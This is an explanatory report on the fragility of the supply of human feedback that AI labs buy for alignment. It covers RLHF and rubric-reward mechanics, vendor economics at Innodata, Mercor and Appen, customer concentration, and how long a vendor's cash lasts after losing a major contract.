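# Supply chain fragility in the human feedback used to align AI models

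## What human feedback do AI labs buy, and how does it reach them?

Human feedback is the judgements, corrections, examples and grading criteria that people produce to train or test an AI model. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not yet very useful. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such a model, asked for the capital of France, may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Human feedback provides evidence of what a good answer looks like. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which develop the most capable general models, buy much of this feedback from annotation vendors, which recruit and manage the people who produce it.

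Fragility here means the chance that this supply stops, shrinks or changes in quality faster than a lab can replace it. Replacement time matters most. A vendor could lose a thousand workers without harming any model if the lab finds equivalent people within a week, but losing a dozen specialists could do harm if replacing them takes months. The definition includes quality because data can keep arriving on schedule after the people who make it have changed.

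Most contracts for human feedback are secret. A few buyers have published what they ordered and from whom, and those facts are reliable. Journalists have learned much more from workers and vendors' staff, many of whom spoke under pseudonyms. The rest is inference and promotional claims from vendors and their investors, who are among the sources most willing to talk.

### Five products

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. A lab can buy several kinds of human feedback related to that question.

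A lab can buy an example answer, such as a pharmacist's version of the reply that the model should have given. Workers often call this a "golden output", according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 of them. Some also write out every step that led them to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that the model can imitate the reasoning as well as the result.

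An AI lab can buy preference comparisons, in which a person records which of two replies is better. The replies may come from one model or two. A collection of these records is called preference data.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, for grading any reply to a given question. The Advisor Perspectives column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (February 2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for human lawyers. The comparison is roughly right, since the expert writes the marking scheme and other people or machines apply it.

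Red-teaming is an attempt to make the model misbehave. Someone might pose as a desperate patient and plead with it to recommend a dangerous dose. The lab wants the successful attempts because they show what needs fixing. Vendors also sell "stumpers", which are ordinary requests that the model cannot handle. Dzieza found that labs sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their model fails, so the worker has to find such a prompt before writing the rubric.

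Finally, a lab can pay people to grade a model's answers on a test. For example, clinicians might score its replies to a fixed set of medical questions. The lab uses the scores to judge how good the model is, whether or not it also trains on them. A test for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour is a safety evaluation.

One vendor may sell nearly all of this. Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies for investors, lists Mercor's products as feedback for training, example answers, model evaluation, rubrics and the construction of training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and is scored automatically). Judging from this list, trouble at a single supplier could affect both the training of a model and the tests meant to catch its faults, though it is mostly unknown which labs buy training feedback and evaluation from the same vendor.

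### From one judgement to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that turns comparisons into behaviour. Lambert describes the classic recipe, the one behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. The lab trains the raw model on about 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them.
2. The lab gathers comparisons on about 100,000 prompts (OpenAI's paper used 33,000) and trains a reward model on them. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, high if people would probably like the answer.
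3. The model writes answers to another 100,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the ibuprofen example, answer A mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some tablets less effective, and it suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B is shorter and friendlier but contains no warning. The lab has to settle who chooses between them, and how.

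The chip company NVIDIA describes its procedure in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Three to five people independently scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and gave a sentence or two of reasons. If four people scored our pair −2, −2, −3 and +1, NVIDIA would keep the three scores that agree most and drop the +1. The remaining scores average −2.33, which rounds to −2, meaning that A is better. If even the three closest scores were more than two points apart, NVIDIA would discard the pair as too subjective or too carelessly judged.

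Now the reward model has to learn from that verdict. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning scores into the odds of a paired contest:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap counts, so scores of 4 and 3 amount to the same thing as scores of 1 and 0. (Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, writes the same formula as a ratio of exponentials, exp r(A) over exp r(A) plus exp r(B). Divide top and bottom by exp r(A) and the version above drops out.)

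Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The gap is −0.5, which implies a probability P of only 38% that a person prefers A. People did prefer A, so training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make that recorded choice more probable. The usual penalty is −log P, which is 0.97 here and would fall to 0.31 if the gap reached +1. The strength of the push on the gap is 1 − P, which is 0.62 at the starting gap and only 0.05 once A leads by 3.

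By the same arithmetic, a mistaken label pushes the reward model hardest where it was most confidently right. If A's score is already 3 higher than B's and a tired worker clicks on B by mistake, the nudge toward B has a strength of 0.95.

In the third step no person is involved at all. The reward model scores fresh answers by the thousand, and the lab adjusts the chatbot to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

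where x is a prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the same model before this step began. KL is a measure of how far the two have drifted apart in the answers they tend to give, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that brake, the model can wander off into strange answers that the reward model happens to score highly and that no person ever judged.

A finite batch of human judgements steers many later answers, so a lab whose supply stopped could keep training on the data it already had. It is harder to say for how long. Lambert notes that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training instead of three steps, but the labs have not released the full details, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those rounds use new human judgements.

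### The route of an order

NVIDIA's dataset is also a rare case in which the suppliers are named. Wang and colleagues took real users' prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Scale AI found and managed the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated did the same for the 13 languages in the multilingual part. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA wrote the guidelines, which explained in some detail what "better" meant. For code, annotators had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established styles, and in the multilingual part they marked down replies in the wrong language. They could search the web but could not use AI tools. The work produced 40,476 finished comparisons. At three to five judgements each, that is roughly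 121,000 to 202,000 individual judgements, not counting those on items that NVIDIA discarded.

Nothing comparable exists for frontier labs' own orders, and Dzieza's reporting is the best substitute. People across the industry described the same pattern to him. A lab discovers that its model is weak at, say, chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists work until there is enough for a batch, the batch goes to the lab, and the job pauses while the lab checks how the data affects the model. The lab may then want something slightly different. The new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's cost estimate proves wrong, and the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. After the next batch, the lab may change the specification again, decide it has enough data, or go to another vendor.

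Katya (a pseudonym), a former freelance journalist, entered this supply chain through a LinkedIn post from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which promised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to a different company, Mercor, where an AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her a contract, subject to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already at work. Each wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. One such task took several hours, and the result went to reviewers elsewhere. Managers called the customer "the client". Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and within days a supervisor announced its cancellation.

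There can be more links than these. Felicis, a venture capital firm, recounts in its profile of Mercor that the company began in this business by supplying more than 1,000 engineers to Scale AI, which put them to work for frontier labs. The engineers complained about missed pay and a badly run platform, and Mercor's founders decided to deal with customers directly. For a while, then, an engineer's judgement passed through two companies before it reached the lab that wanted it. (An investor in the firm that cut out the middleman is not a neutral witness on how bad the middleman was, but the arrangement itself is not something Felicis had much reason to invent.)

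The lab knows what the data is for and can measure whether it worked. It probably knows much less about who did the work, especially when there is a subcontractor, though NVIDIA at least could count its annotators by country. The vendor knows the customer and the specification but often not what the customer will want next. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that labs "want to keep us in the dark", sometimes because they are shopping around and sometimes because they have not worked out what they need.

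Workers know the least, since they get only a codename and a set of instructions. If they find out who the customer is, their contracts forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. One worker marked, to the millisecond, when people started and stopped speaking in short audio clips, and could only guess that he was helping a chatbot to converse more naturally. The secrecy isn't total, though. In 2025, about 5,000 people on one Mercor project were tagging Instagram videos for Meta. But workers who don't know what their judgements are for can't easily notice when the instructions are wrong for the purpose, and reviewers who don't know may miss it too.

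### From cheap ratings to expert criteria

Early on, AI labs bought human feedback in bulk. Thousands of people hired by companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote sample replies and graded chatbots' answers, and a reasonably careful reader could do much of this work. Some kinds of data work paid very little. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), a study of Sama, an outsourcing company with centres in East Africa, cites an investigation that found the company's content moderators earning less than $2 an hour.

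Dzieza reports that by early 2025, people in the industry increasingly worried that this method had plateaued. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for serious work. The ibuprofen example shows how that might happen, because a layperson in a hurry may well prefer the friendlier answer without the warning. Programming was the exception. A computer can run code to test whether it works, so the model can learn by trial and error without human involvement. No such check exists for a legal memo or a treatment plan, so labs set out to build one by paying professionals to write down what makes such work good.

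*Rubrics as Rewards* is the title of a 2025 paper and also a fair summary of the technique. Following *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion j gets a weight w_j and a check c_j, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

A pharmacist might give 5 points for saying that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken the tablets, 3 for sending the user to a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for naming a safer painkiller. Answer A above meets the first two criteria, so it scores 0.8. Answer B scores 0. If the only criterion is "matches the correct answer", the formula reduces to the automatic marking that already worked for code and mathematics, so the paper treats automatic marking as a special case of rubrics.

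There is decent evidence that this works. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment by Mehta and colleagues that replaced programmed checks with expert-written criteria as the training reward. The gains carried over to AI agent tests that were not part of the training, and appeared in models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The survey also reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

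For the supply chain, the important difference between comparisons and rubrics is how much one person's mistake can affect. A comparison is one data point among tens of thousands, and three or four other annotators have usually judged the same pair. One expert may write a rubric alone, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of answers. If a pharmacist leaves a dangerous drug interaction out of a rubric, the model grades all of those answers without checking for it. Review presumably catches some of these omissions, but no vendor has published how many.

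Expertise costs more, and pay has risen accordingly. A Mercor listing for finance experts offered up to $150 an hour in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) also found bilingual work at $10 and a claimed company-wide average of $86. In October recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The extremes make the headlines, though. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count by a job board that tracks vendors' public listings, gives a better idea of the spread. These are median advertised hourly rates on 4 December 2026:

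| Kind of work | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Red-teaming and AI safety, roles open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) |

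Hiring in different countries explains only part of the gap. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offers more than four times the rate of the worst for the same kind of work. Either the platforms are hiring quite different people under the same job title or the work has no settled market price. Workers can also earn less than an advertised rate suggests. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first for harder tasks, and another Mercor worker told Dzieza that he switched off the time-tracking software and worked unpaid to meet his targets.

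Low-paid work has not gone away either. The Instagram tagging job paid $21 an hour until November 2025, when Mercor ended it and invited the same people to do the same job for $16.

### The vendors

Nine names come up repeatedly:

- Scale AI, a pioneer of data labelling, advertises a pool of more than 700,000 graduates.
- Surge AI runs a work platform called Data Annotation Tech and promotes its Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals.
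- Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring site with AI interviewers and has about 30,000 professionals at work each week, by its own count.
- Turing recruits engineers and other professionals for labs; Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) groups it with Scale, Surge and Mercor as a sort of Uber for AI-training talent.
- Handshake, a job-search site for students and recent graduates, began steering its users into AI training work in 2025.
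- micro1 is a newer recruiter of experts, with a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science.
- Appen, an Australian company, built its business on high-volume labelling by a large international crowd.
- Innodata, an American company, came to AI data from digitising and structuring documents.
- Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit that brought digital work to poor communities; it is now a for-profit company, and when Muldoon and colleagues visited in 2023 it employed annotators at centres in Kenya and Uganda.

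The companies share some of their workers. Dzieza found that Mercor's workers sign up with Handshake, micro1 or another rival while they wait for a paused project to resume. A lab that switches vendors in a hurry may therefore end up with some of the same people, which makes a vendor easier to replace. For the same reason, a lab with three vendors may not have three independent sources of judgement.

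## How concentrated is the trade among vendors and buyers?

A vendor with dozens of customers may get most of its income from one of them. A lab may likewise send nearly all its work to one of its several vendors. There are good public figures for how much some vendors depend on a few buyers, because US accounting rules require listed companies to disclose every customer that brings in 10% or more of their revenue, though they can withhold the customer's name. The public evidence on how much labs depend on particular vendors is mostly fragmentary, because no such rule requires labs to disclose how they divide their orders and frontier labs don't volunteer it.

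### Innodata's largest customer

Innodata is the best-documented case, because it is listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange and does most of its business with AI developers. According to Innodata's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), one customer provided about 58% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in 2024, and no other customer reached 10% in either year. Revenue was this concentrated even though Innodata's customers included several AI labs and five of the "Magnificent Seven", the giant US technology companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

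The dollar amounts make the dependence clearer. Revenue grew from $170.5 million to $251.7 million, so the customer's spending rose from about $82 million to about $146 million. That is roughly four fifths of the company's growth for the year. Innodata also runs a medical-records platform and a public relations software business, which have little to do with training AI. Without those two, the customer's share of 2025 revenue rises to about 66%. (Even the remaining business isn't all human feedback, since it includes raw training data and help with deploying models.)

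At the end of 2025, one customer, presumably the same one, also owed 63% of the money Innodata was due from customers. A dispute with that customer could therefore delay payment for finished work as well as future orders.

The contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. A framework agreement sets the general terms, and separate orders fix the scope, price and length of each project. Customers generally have no duty to order more and can leave on 30 to 90 days' notice, or less for some projects. The usual example is Google, which ended its contract with Appen in 2024. A dominant customer can also use its bargaining power without leaving. Innodata warns its shareholders that major customers may demand new terms or lower prices as a condition of staying.

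A vendor's work for a customer can change a lot while the relationship looks steady. In Innodata's *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), management told investors that it had retired post-training work for its largest customer worth about $20 million a year, or about a seventh of what that customer paid in 2025. (Post-training is everything after the model has learned to predict text, including RLHF.) Other work for the same customer more than replaced the revenue, but some of it was data for the earlier, text-prediction stage. An investor could reasonably consider the change unimportant, but it may have mattered for the supply of human judgements, because the new projects may have needed different people.

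Innodata's largest customer accounted for 56% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (Quartr, *Innodata (INOD) Q3 2025 earnings summary*) and 37% in the second quarter of 2026, when another customer was close behind (EconoTimes, *Innodata Shares Drop More Than 25% After India Job-Cut Reports*, 2026). The second customer became the largest in the following quarter (Kearing, *What Innodata (INOD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 2026). Management described the two as comparable in scale but gave no percentages.

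| Period | Largest customer | Second-largest customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48% | under 10% |
| 2025 | 58% | under 10% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37% | 34% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | no figure given | comparable to the largest |

The old customer's share of revenue fell from 56% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% in the second quarter of 2026, but the customer probably hadn't cut its spending much. The 56% came to about $35 million. If revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was close to the $95.6 million of the following quarter, the 37% also came to about $35 million, and the share fell because somebody else started buying.

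The customer that became Innodata's largest had supplied less than 5% of its revenue a year earlier, or about $3 million in the quarter. Innodata's results announcement, *Revenue Up 54% Year-Over-Year, Beats Consensus by 18%* (2026), forecast about $51 million of 2026 revenue from an unnamed Big Tech company that had bought nothing from it twelve months before the announcement. That company is probably the same customer.

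Innodata has diversified only somewhat. It went from depending on one giant company to depending on two, and losing either would take away about a third of its revenue. The older of the two ended a program in mid-October. More customers may follow. Kearing reports that Innodata expects over $20 million in 2027 from another operator of giant data centres, which had spent about $3.1 million over the previous 12 months. That revenue may not arrive, because customers can leave on 90 days' notice.

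### Putting a number on it

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A market with only one company scores 100² = 10,000, while a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Squaring gives the largest shares the most weight.

Innodata's largest customer in 2025 gives

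58² = 3,364

before anyone else enters the sum. The others can't add much, since together they made up 42% of revenue and each stayed under 10%. At the extreme, four of them were just short of 10% and a fifth had the remaining 2%, which adds about 404 points. The full index for 2025 therefore lay somewhere between 3,364 and about 3,770. For the second quarter of 2026, the two largest customers alone give 37² + 34² = 2,525.

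US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so Innodata was far over the line in 2025 and still over it after its second big customer arrived. But this is only an analogy. Regulators chose 1,800 for companies that sell in the same market, to help judge whether a merger would leave buyers with too little choice. Innodata's customers are buyers, and all they have in common here is a supplier. The threshold was never meant to predict when a supplier is in danger, which also depends on things like its cash reserves and how quickly it can cut costs. (Innodata had about $164 million in cash and no debt at the end of September 2026, which is a decent cushion.)

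We also can't infer the labs' choices from a score of 3,364. Outsiders don't know how much of its human feedback the customer behind the 58% gets from Innodata. The share could be as small as a twentieth, and the customer might be able to do without it.

### Mercor's revenue, gross and net

Mercor is private, and its figures come from leaked financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking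 Machines Lab.

The 91% covers the makers of foundation models as a group, with no breakdown by company, though some summaries wrongly credit it to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. If the five named labs split it equally, each would have about 18% and together they would add 1,656 points to the index, which is under the 1,800 line. If one lab accounted for nearly all of it, the index would be above 8,000. Mercor therefore clearly depends on one industry, but whether it depends on one company is unknown. Having five customers would protect it if one of them left, but not if all five found a way to train models with fewer experts.

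Gross revenue also includes the money a vendor passes on to its workers. If a lab pays a vendor $90 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the vendor pays the lawyer $60, the vendor's gross revenue is $90 and its net revenue, as used here, is $30. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That implies that roughly $409 million of the $614 million went to contractors and $205 million stayed with Mercor.

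According to the same summary, Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Innodata's was about 40% in 2025. Mercor's revenue for half a year was about 2.4 times Innodata's for all of 2025, but what it kept after direct costs was only about twice as much.

Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. Spread over 26 weeks, its $409 million payout comes to about $525 per person per week, or about six hours of work at the company's claimed average of $86 an hour. These figures come from different months and Mercor supplied some of them, so the true number could easily be four or ten hours, but it is very unlikely to be forty. A typical Mercor expert probably can't live on this income alone, and has good reason to sign up with Mercor's rivals.

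Mercor expects its dependence on the labs to fall. It forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will bring in more revenue than the makers of foundation models by 2028, and that the model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It already names Citi and the finance companies Ramp and Blue Owl as customers. Companies use forecasts like this to raise money, so it may be optimistic. Innodata did show in 2026 that a vendor's customer mix can change within a year, but it did so by adding a second technology giant, a smaller change than selling to banks would be.

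More strangely, Mercor expects to keep 46% of revenue after direct costs in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, no more than 44 cents of each dollar of revenue could go to contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Labs would have to pay more for the same hour of work, experts would have to accept less, or Mercor would have to sell more products that don't require experts' time.

### The vendors with closed books

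Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1 are also private companies and don't have to publish accounts. Press reports in mid-2025 put Surge's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale's at about $870 million. If that is right, Surge's revenue was about six times Innodata's that year, and Innodata, which has the best public figures, was one of the smaller companies. The press figures are now two years old, and Mercor has since taken in more in six months than in the whole of the year before, so they can't be used to tell which company is largest today. They also don't show how much of the revenue came from each customer, so it would be a guess to say that Surge depends on one buyer as Innodata did.

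The vendors' market shares can't be estimated with any confidence, because nobody agrees on how big the market is. Innodata cites an estimate by the research firm Grand View Research that data collection and labelling was worth $3.8 billion worldwide in 2024 and would grow by about 28% a year, which implies about $6.3 billion for 2026. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, which would give one three-year-old company nearly a third of the world market. It seems more likely that the estimate is too low or measures something else.

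The index depends heavily on the missing market shares. If the nine vendors that come up most often split the market equally, the index would be about 1,111. If one had 40% and the other eight split the rest equally, it would be 2,050. Only the second market would be highly concentrated by the regulators' standard, even though the vendors are the same in both.

### How many vendors does a lab have?

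In the cases that are public, buyers use more than one vendor. Mercor lists OpenAI and Google as customers, and 茄子 describes both as long-standing customers of Scale AI. NVIDIA divided its preference dataset between Scale and Translated. Innodata's customers include five of the Magnificent Seven, so it must share at least some of them with these rivals too.

None of this shows how labs divide the work among their vendors. A lab that gives 80% of its work to one vendor and 5% to each of four others has a concentration index of 6,500, compared with 2,000 if all five had equal shares. Apart from a few leaked figures, such as Google's spending with Scale AI, outsiders can't tell how evenly a real lab splits its work. The split may also vary by subject. A lab might have five interchangeable vendors for raters of everyday chat but only one for virologists to help with a safety test.

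Several vendors may also fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has three vendors, and each has a 10% chance of failing it in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each vendor's 10% come from a shared cause that makes all three fail at once. The chance of losing all three rises to about 2%, twenty times higher, even though each vendor is as reliable as before.

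Vendors might share workers, since Mercor's experts also sign up with its rivals. If pay for some speciality rose sharply outside AI, or if a court ruled against the way these companies classify contractors, several vendors could run short of the same people in the same month. One vendor can also recruit for another, as Mercor did when it supplied Scale AI with engineers.

Software is harder to judge. Innodata licenses some of its software from other companies and expects delays if it loses a licence and has to find a substitute. It also keeps customers' data and its own applications partly on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The first three belong to the Magnificent Seven, and five of the seven are Innodata's customers, so at least one company must be both a customer and a cloud provider to Innodata. Other vendors very likely rent from the same few hosts, although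 they publish no inventory of their tools. Cloud failures tend to last for hours, which a lab can tolerate. A security flaw in shared software is more serious, because customers may stay away long after engineers have fixed it. The breach at Mercor in March 2026 began with an attack of this general kind, through the company's suppliers.

Shared experts seem to be the most important link because they take the longest to replace. But nobody has published a measurement of how much of the workforce is shared. It could be a tenth or most of it.

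### Is any one vendor replaceable?

There is a good case that this concentration matters less than it seems. Innodata tells its shareholders that relatively few barriers keep new companies out of its markets. It names nine direct competitors, including Surge, Scale, Mercor, Turing and Appen, and eight consulting and outsourcing firms that could do some of the same work. It also counts its customers' own staff as competition. However, a listed company has legal reasons to mention every threat it can think of, so this passage alone is weak evidence.

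More recent events are much better evidence that a large AI lab need not depend on any one vendor. Mercor did not exist before 2023. Innodata's new customer went from buying nothing to being its largest source of revenue in about a year and a half, and signed one program worth $29 million in a single quarter. Relying so heavily on a new client looks dangerous for Innodata, but it is also evidence that a big technology company can go from hardly using a supplier to spending tens of millions of dollars with it within months.

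The example carries over only partly to human feedback. The $29 million program covered data for the text-prediction stage, and a vendor can expand that kind of work without recruiting more specialists such as cardiologists. The buyer also chose when to add the supplier. A lab whose vendor collapsed halfway through a training run would have to pause the run while it wrote new instructions, vetted new reviewers and checked that their judgements matched those of the previous reviewers.

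Low barriers to entry help less when experts are scarce. A start-up can set up a website and an AI interviewer in weeks, but it then has to recruit from the same oncologists and tax lawyers as every other vendor, so it adds another route to those experts and only a few new ones. Additional vendors therefore protect buyers well if one company fails, since its workers are still there and probably looking for work, but do little to protect them from a shortage of experts.

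For ordinary rating work, vendors probably depend on labs much more than labs depend on them. For rare expertise, the dependence may be more even, and the lab may even be the more dependent side when one company has signed up most of the people who can do the job. One of Innodata's customers ended a program in mid-October. Innodata hopes new programs with the same customer will replace the lost revenue by the first quarter of 2027, but it was still negotiating several of them when it announced this in November. No lab has published a comparable estimate of how long it would need to replace a vendor.

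## Why can the loss of one contract endanger a vendor?

When a large customer leaves an annotation vendor, the income stops within weeks, but many of the costs continue for months. The vendor survives if it can cut those costs or find other work before its cash runs out. Appen lost Google as a customer in early 2024 and recovered. Because it is listed on the Australian stock exchange, it has published nearly every figure an outsider could want. Sama lost Meta in April 2026 and was liquidating its assets by November. The reasons for its failure are much harder to determine because it is a private company.

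### What stops and what doesn't

Like Innodata, Appen sells much of its work one project at a time, and its *Equity raising to provide flexibility to pursue generative AI related opportunities* (2024) says customers usually give 30 days' notice, sometimes less. Much of a vendor's revenue for the next quarter therefore depends on orders that customers have not yet placed. Vendors have little power to demand better terms. Appen counted only five large technology companies as the major buyers of its kind of work, and WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* reports that outsourcing contracts are getting shorter and suppliers' margins thinner.

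The damage to a vendor from losing a contract is roughly the lost gross profit, which is much smaller than the lost revenue. Appen's gross margin on its work for Google was 26%, so of every $100 Google paid, $74 went to Appen's freelance workers and $26 stayed with the company to cover project managers, recruiters, software and offices. When Google stopped ordering, Appen no longer had to pay the freelancers, but it lost the $26 and still had to pay the managers and the rent until it could dismiss people and close offices.

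Appen also pays its workers before its customers pay Appen. Suppose a vendor wins a one-month project worth $5 million at a 26% margin, and the customer pays 60 days after the work ends. The vendor has to find $3.7 million for wages long before it receives anything. A growing vendor can therefore run short of cash even though every project is profitable. After a customer leaves, payments for old work keep arriving for a while, so the vendor's bank balance makes the business look healthier than it is.

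### Appen loses Google

Appen was in trouble before Google left. Its revenue fell from $388.5 million in 2022 to $273.0 million in 2023, and in November 2023 it raised A$30 million by selling new shares at 55 Australian cents each. According to Business News Australia, the shares had peaked at A$42 during the technology boom, when the company was worth A$5 billion. But its finances seemed to be improving, as it had cut its yearly costs by $60 million and was profitable in December 2023.

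On Saturday 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract after a strategic review. All projects would stop by 19 March, 59 days later. The following Monday, Appen told shareholders in its *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) that it had not known of the decision beforehand. Its share price fell by as much as 41% that day, to 27 cents.

Google paid Appen $82.8 million in 2023, about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen's margin on this work was 26% (a figure some news reports mistakenly gave as Google's share of revenue), compared with 36.3% across all customers, so Google supplied only about 22% of gross profit. Much of the work was rating search results. PPC Land's *Appen faces $82.8 Million contract termination from Google* predicted that thousands of raters would lose their jobs.

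Google's monthly spending fell from $6.9 million in January to $4.7 million in February and $1.8 million in March, so the vendor earned less than its normal income during the 59-day notice period it had to prepare.

### How long would the cash have lasted?

A simple formula gives a first estimate:

months of cash = cash ÷ (monthly loss before the customer left + monthly gross profit lost − monthly savings)

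Appen had $32.1 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its underlying loss for the year was $20.4 million, or $1.7 million a month. (The measure is underlying EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, the declining value of assets and one-off costs such as redundancy pay. Appen's figure here also excludes currency gains and losses.) Google's gross profit was 26% of $82.8 million, or about $21.5 million a year, which is $1.8 million a month. With no cuts and no new money, the company would have been losing $41.9 million a year:

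32.1 ÷ (1.7 + 1.8) ≈ 9 months

Nine months is a stress test, and it is too gloomy as a forecast. It assumes that Appen would have gone on losing money at its average rate for 2023, but most of that loss came before the cost cuts took full effect. Appen later published its monthly results, which allow the same sum from other starting points:

| Starting point | Monthly result with Google | Monthly result without Google or new cuts | How long $32.1 million lasts |
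|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | −$1.7 million | −$3.5 million | 9 months |
| October to December 2023 | +$0.9 million | −$0.9 million | about 3 years |
| December 2023 | +$3.2 million | +$1.4 million | indefinitely |

The December figure is too optimistic, because Appen's business outside China usually does best in the second half of the year. The company lost money every month from January to July 2024, on a stricter measure that also counts spending on its own software. The losses averaged just under $1 million a month, which is closest to the middle row, though new cost cuts were reducing them by then.

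The spread in the table matters to anyone judging a vendor from outside. A lab that had looked only at Appen's annual accounts would have expected it to run out of money by the autumn of 2024, but would have been much less worried if it had seen the monthly accounts.

### How Appen recovered

Three weeks after Google's notice, Appen announced in its *Update on cost management* (2024) that it would cut $13.5 million a year in costs tied to Google's projects, mostly by March, and eventually close its offices in Toronto and Bellevue, near Seattle. Making the cuts would cost between $1.5 million and $2.5 million. Adding savings of $13.5 million a year to the nine-month calculation extends the cash to about 13 months. The savings would have delayed the shortfall but not removed it, because they were $8 million a year less than the gross profit Appen had earned from Google.

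Cuts made before Google left probably saved more than the new program did. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) shows that operating expenses were $30.0 million lower in 2024 than in 2023. The new program accounts for at most $13.5 million of that, and it was not in force for the whole year. Most of the rest presumably came from the previous year's savings. Appen survived the loss of Google partly because it happened to be shrinking already for other reasons.

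Appen's revenue from customers other than Google rose by 16%, from $190.4 million to $220.9 million. Its Chinese business added about $24 million and a division selling generative AI projects on Appen's own platform added about $22 million, while its other businesses shrank. The new work also had better margins. As a result, Appen's total gross profit fell by only about $7 million in the year it lost its biggest contract, and its underlying result went from a loss of $20.4 million to a profit of $3.5 million. After all other costs, it still lost $20.0 million, compared with $118.1 million the year before.

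In October 2024 Appen raised A$50 million by selling about 26 million new shares at A$1.92 each. The company had already returned to underlying profit and wanted the money mainly for large, short AI projects that required it to pay workers in advance. Its cash had dropped from $32.1 million to $30.3 million in the nine months since December, less than its monthly losses would suggest, probably because customers were still paying for earlier work.

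The sale shows how quickly a vendor's access to money can change. At January's low of 27 cents, raising A$50 million would have taken about 185 million new shares, more than four fifths as many as already existed. By October, it took new shares equal to 11.6% of existing ones. If Appen had needed the money in February, existing shareholders would have had to give up nearly half the company, if anyone had been willing to buy the shares.

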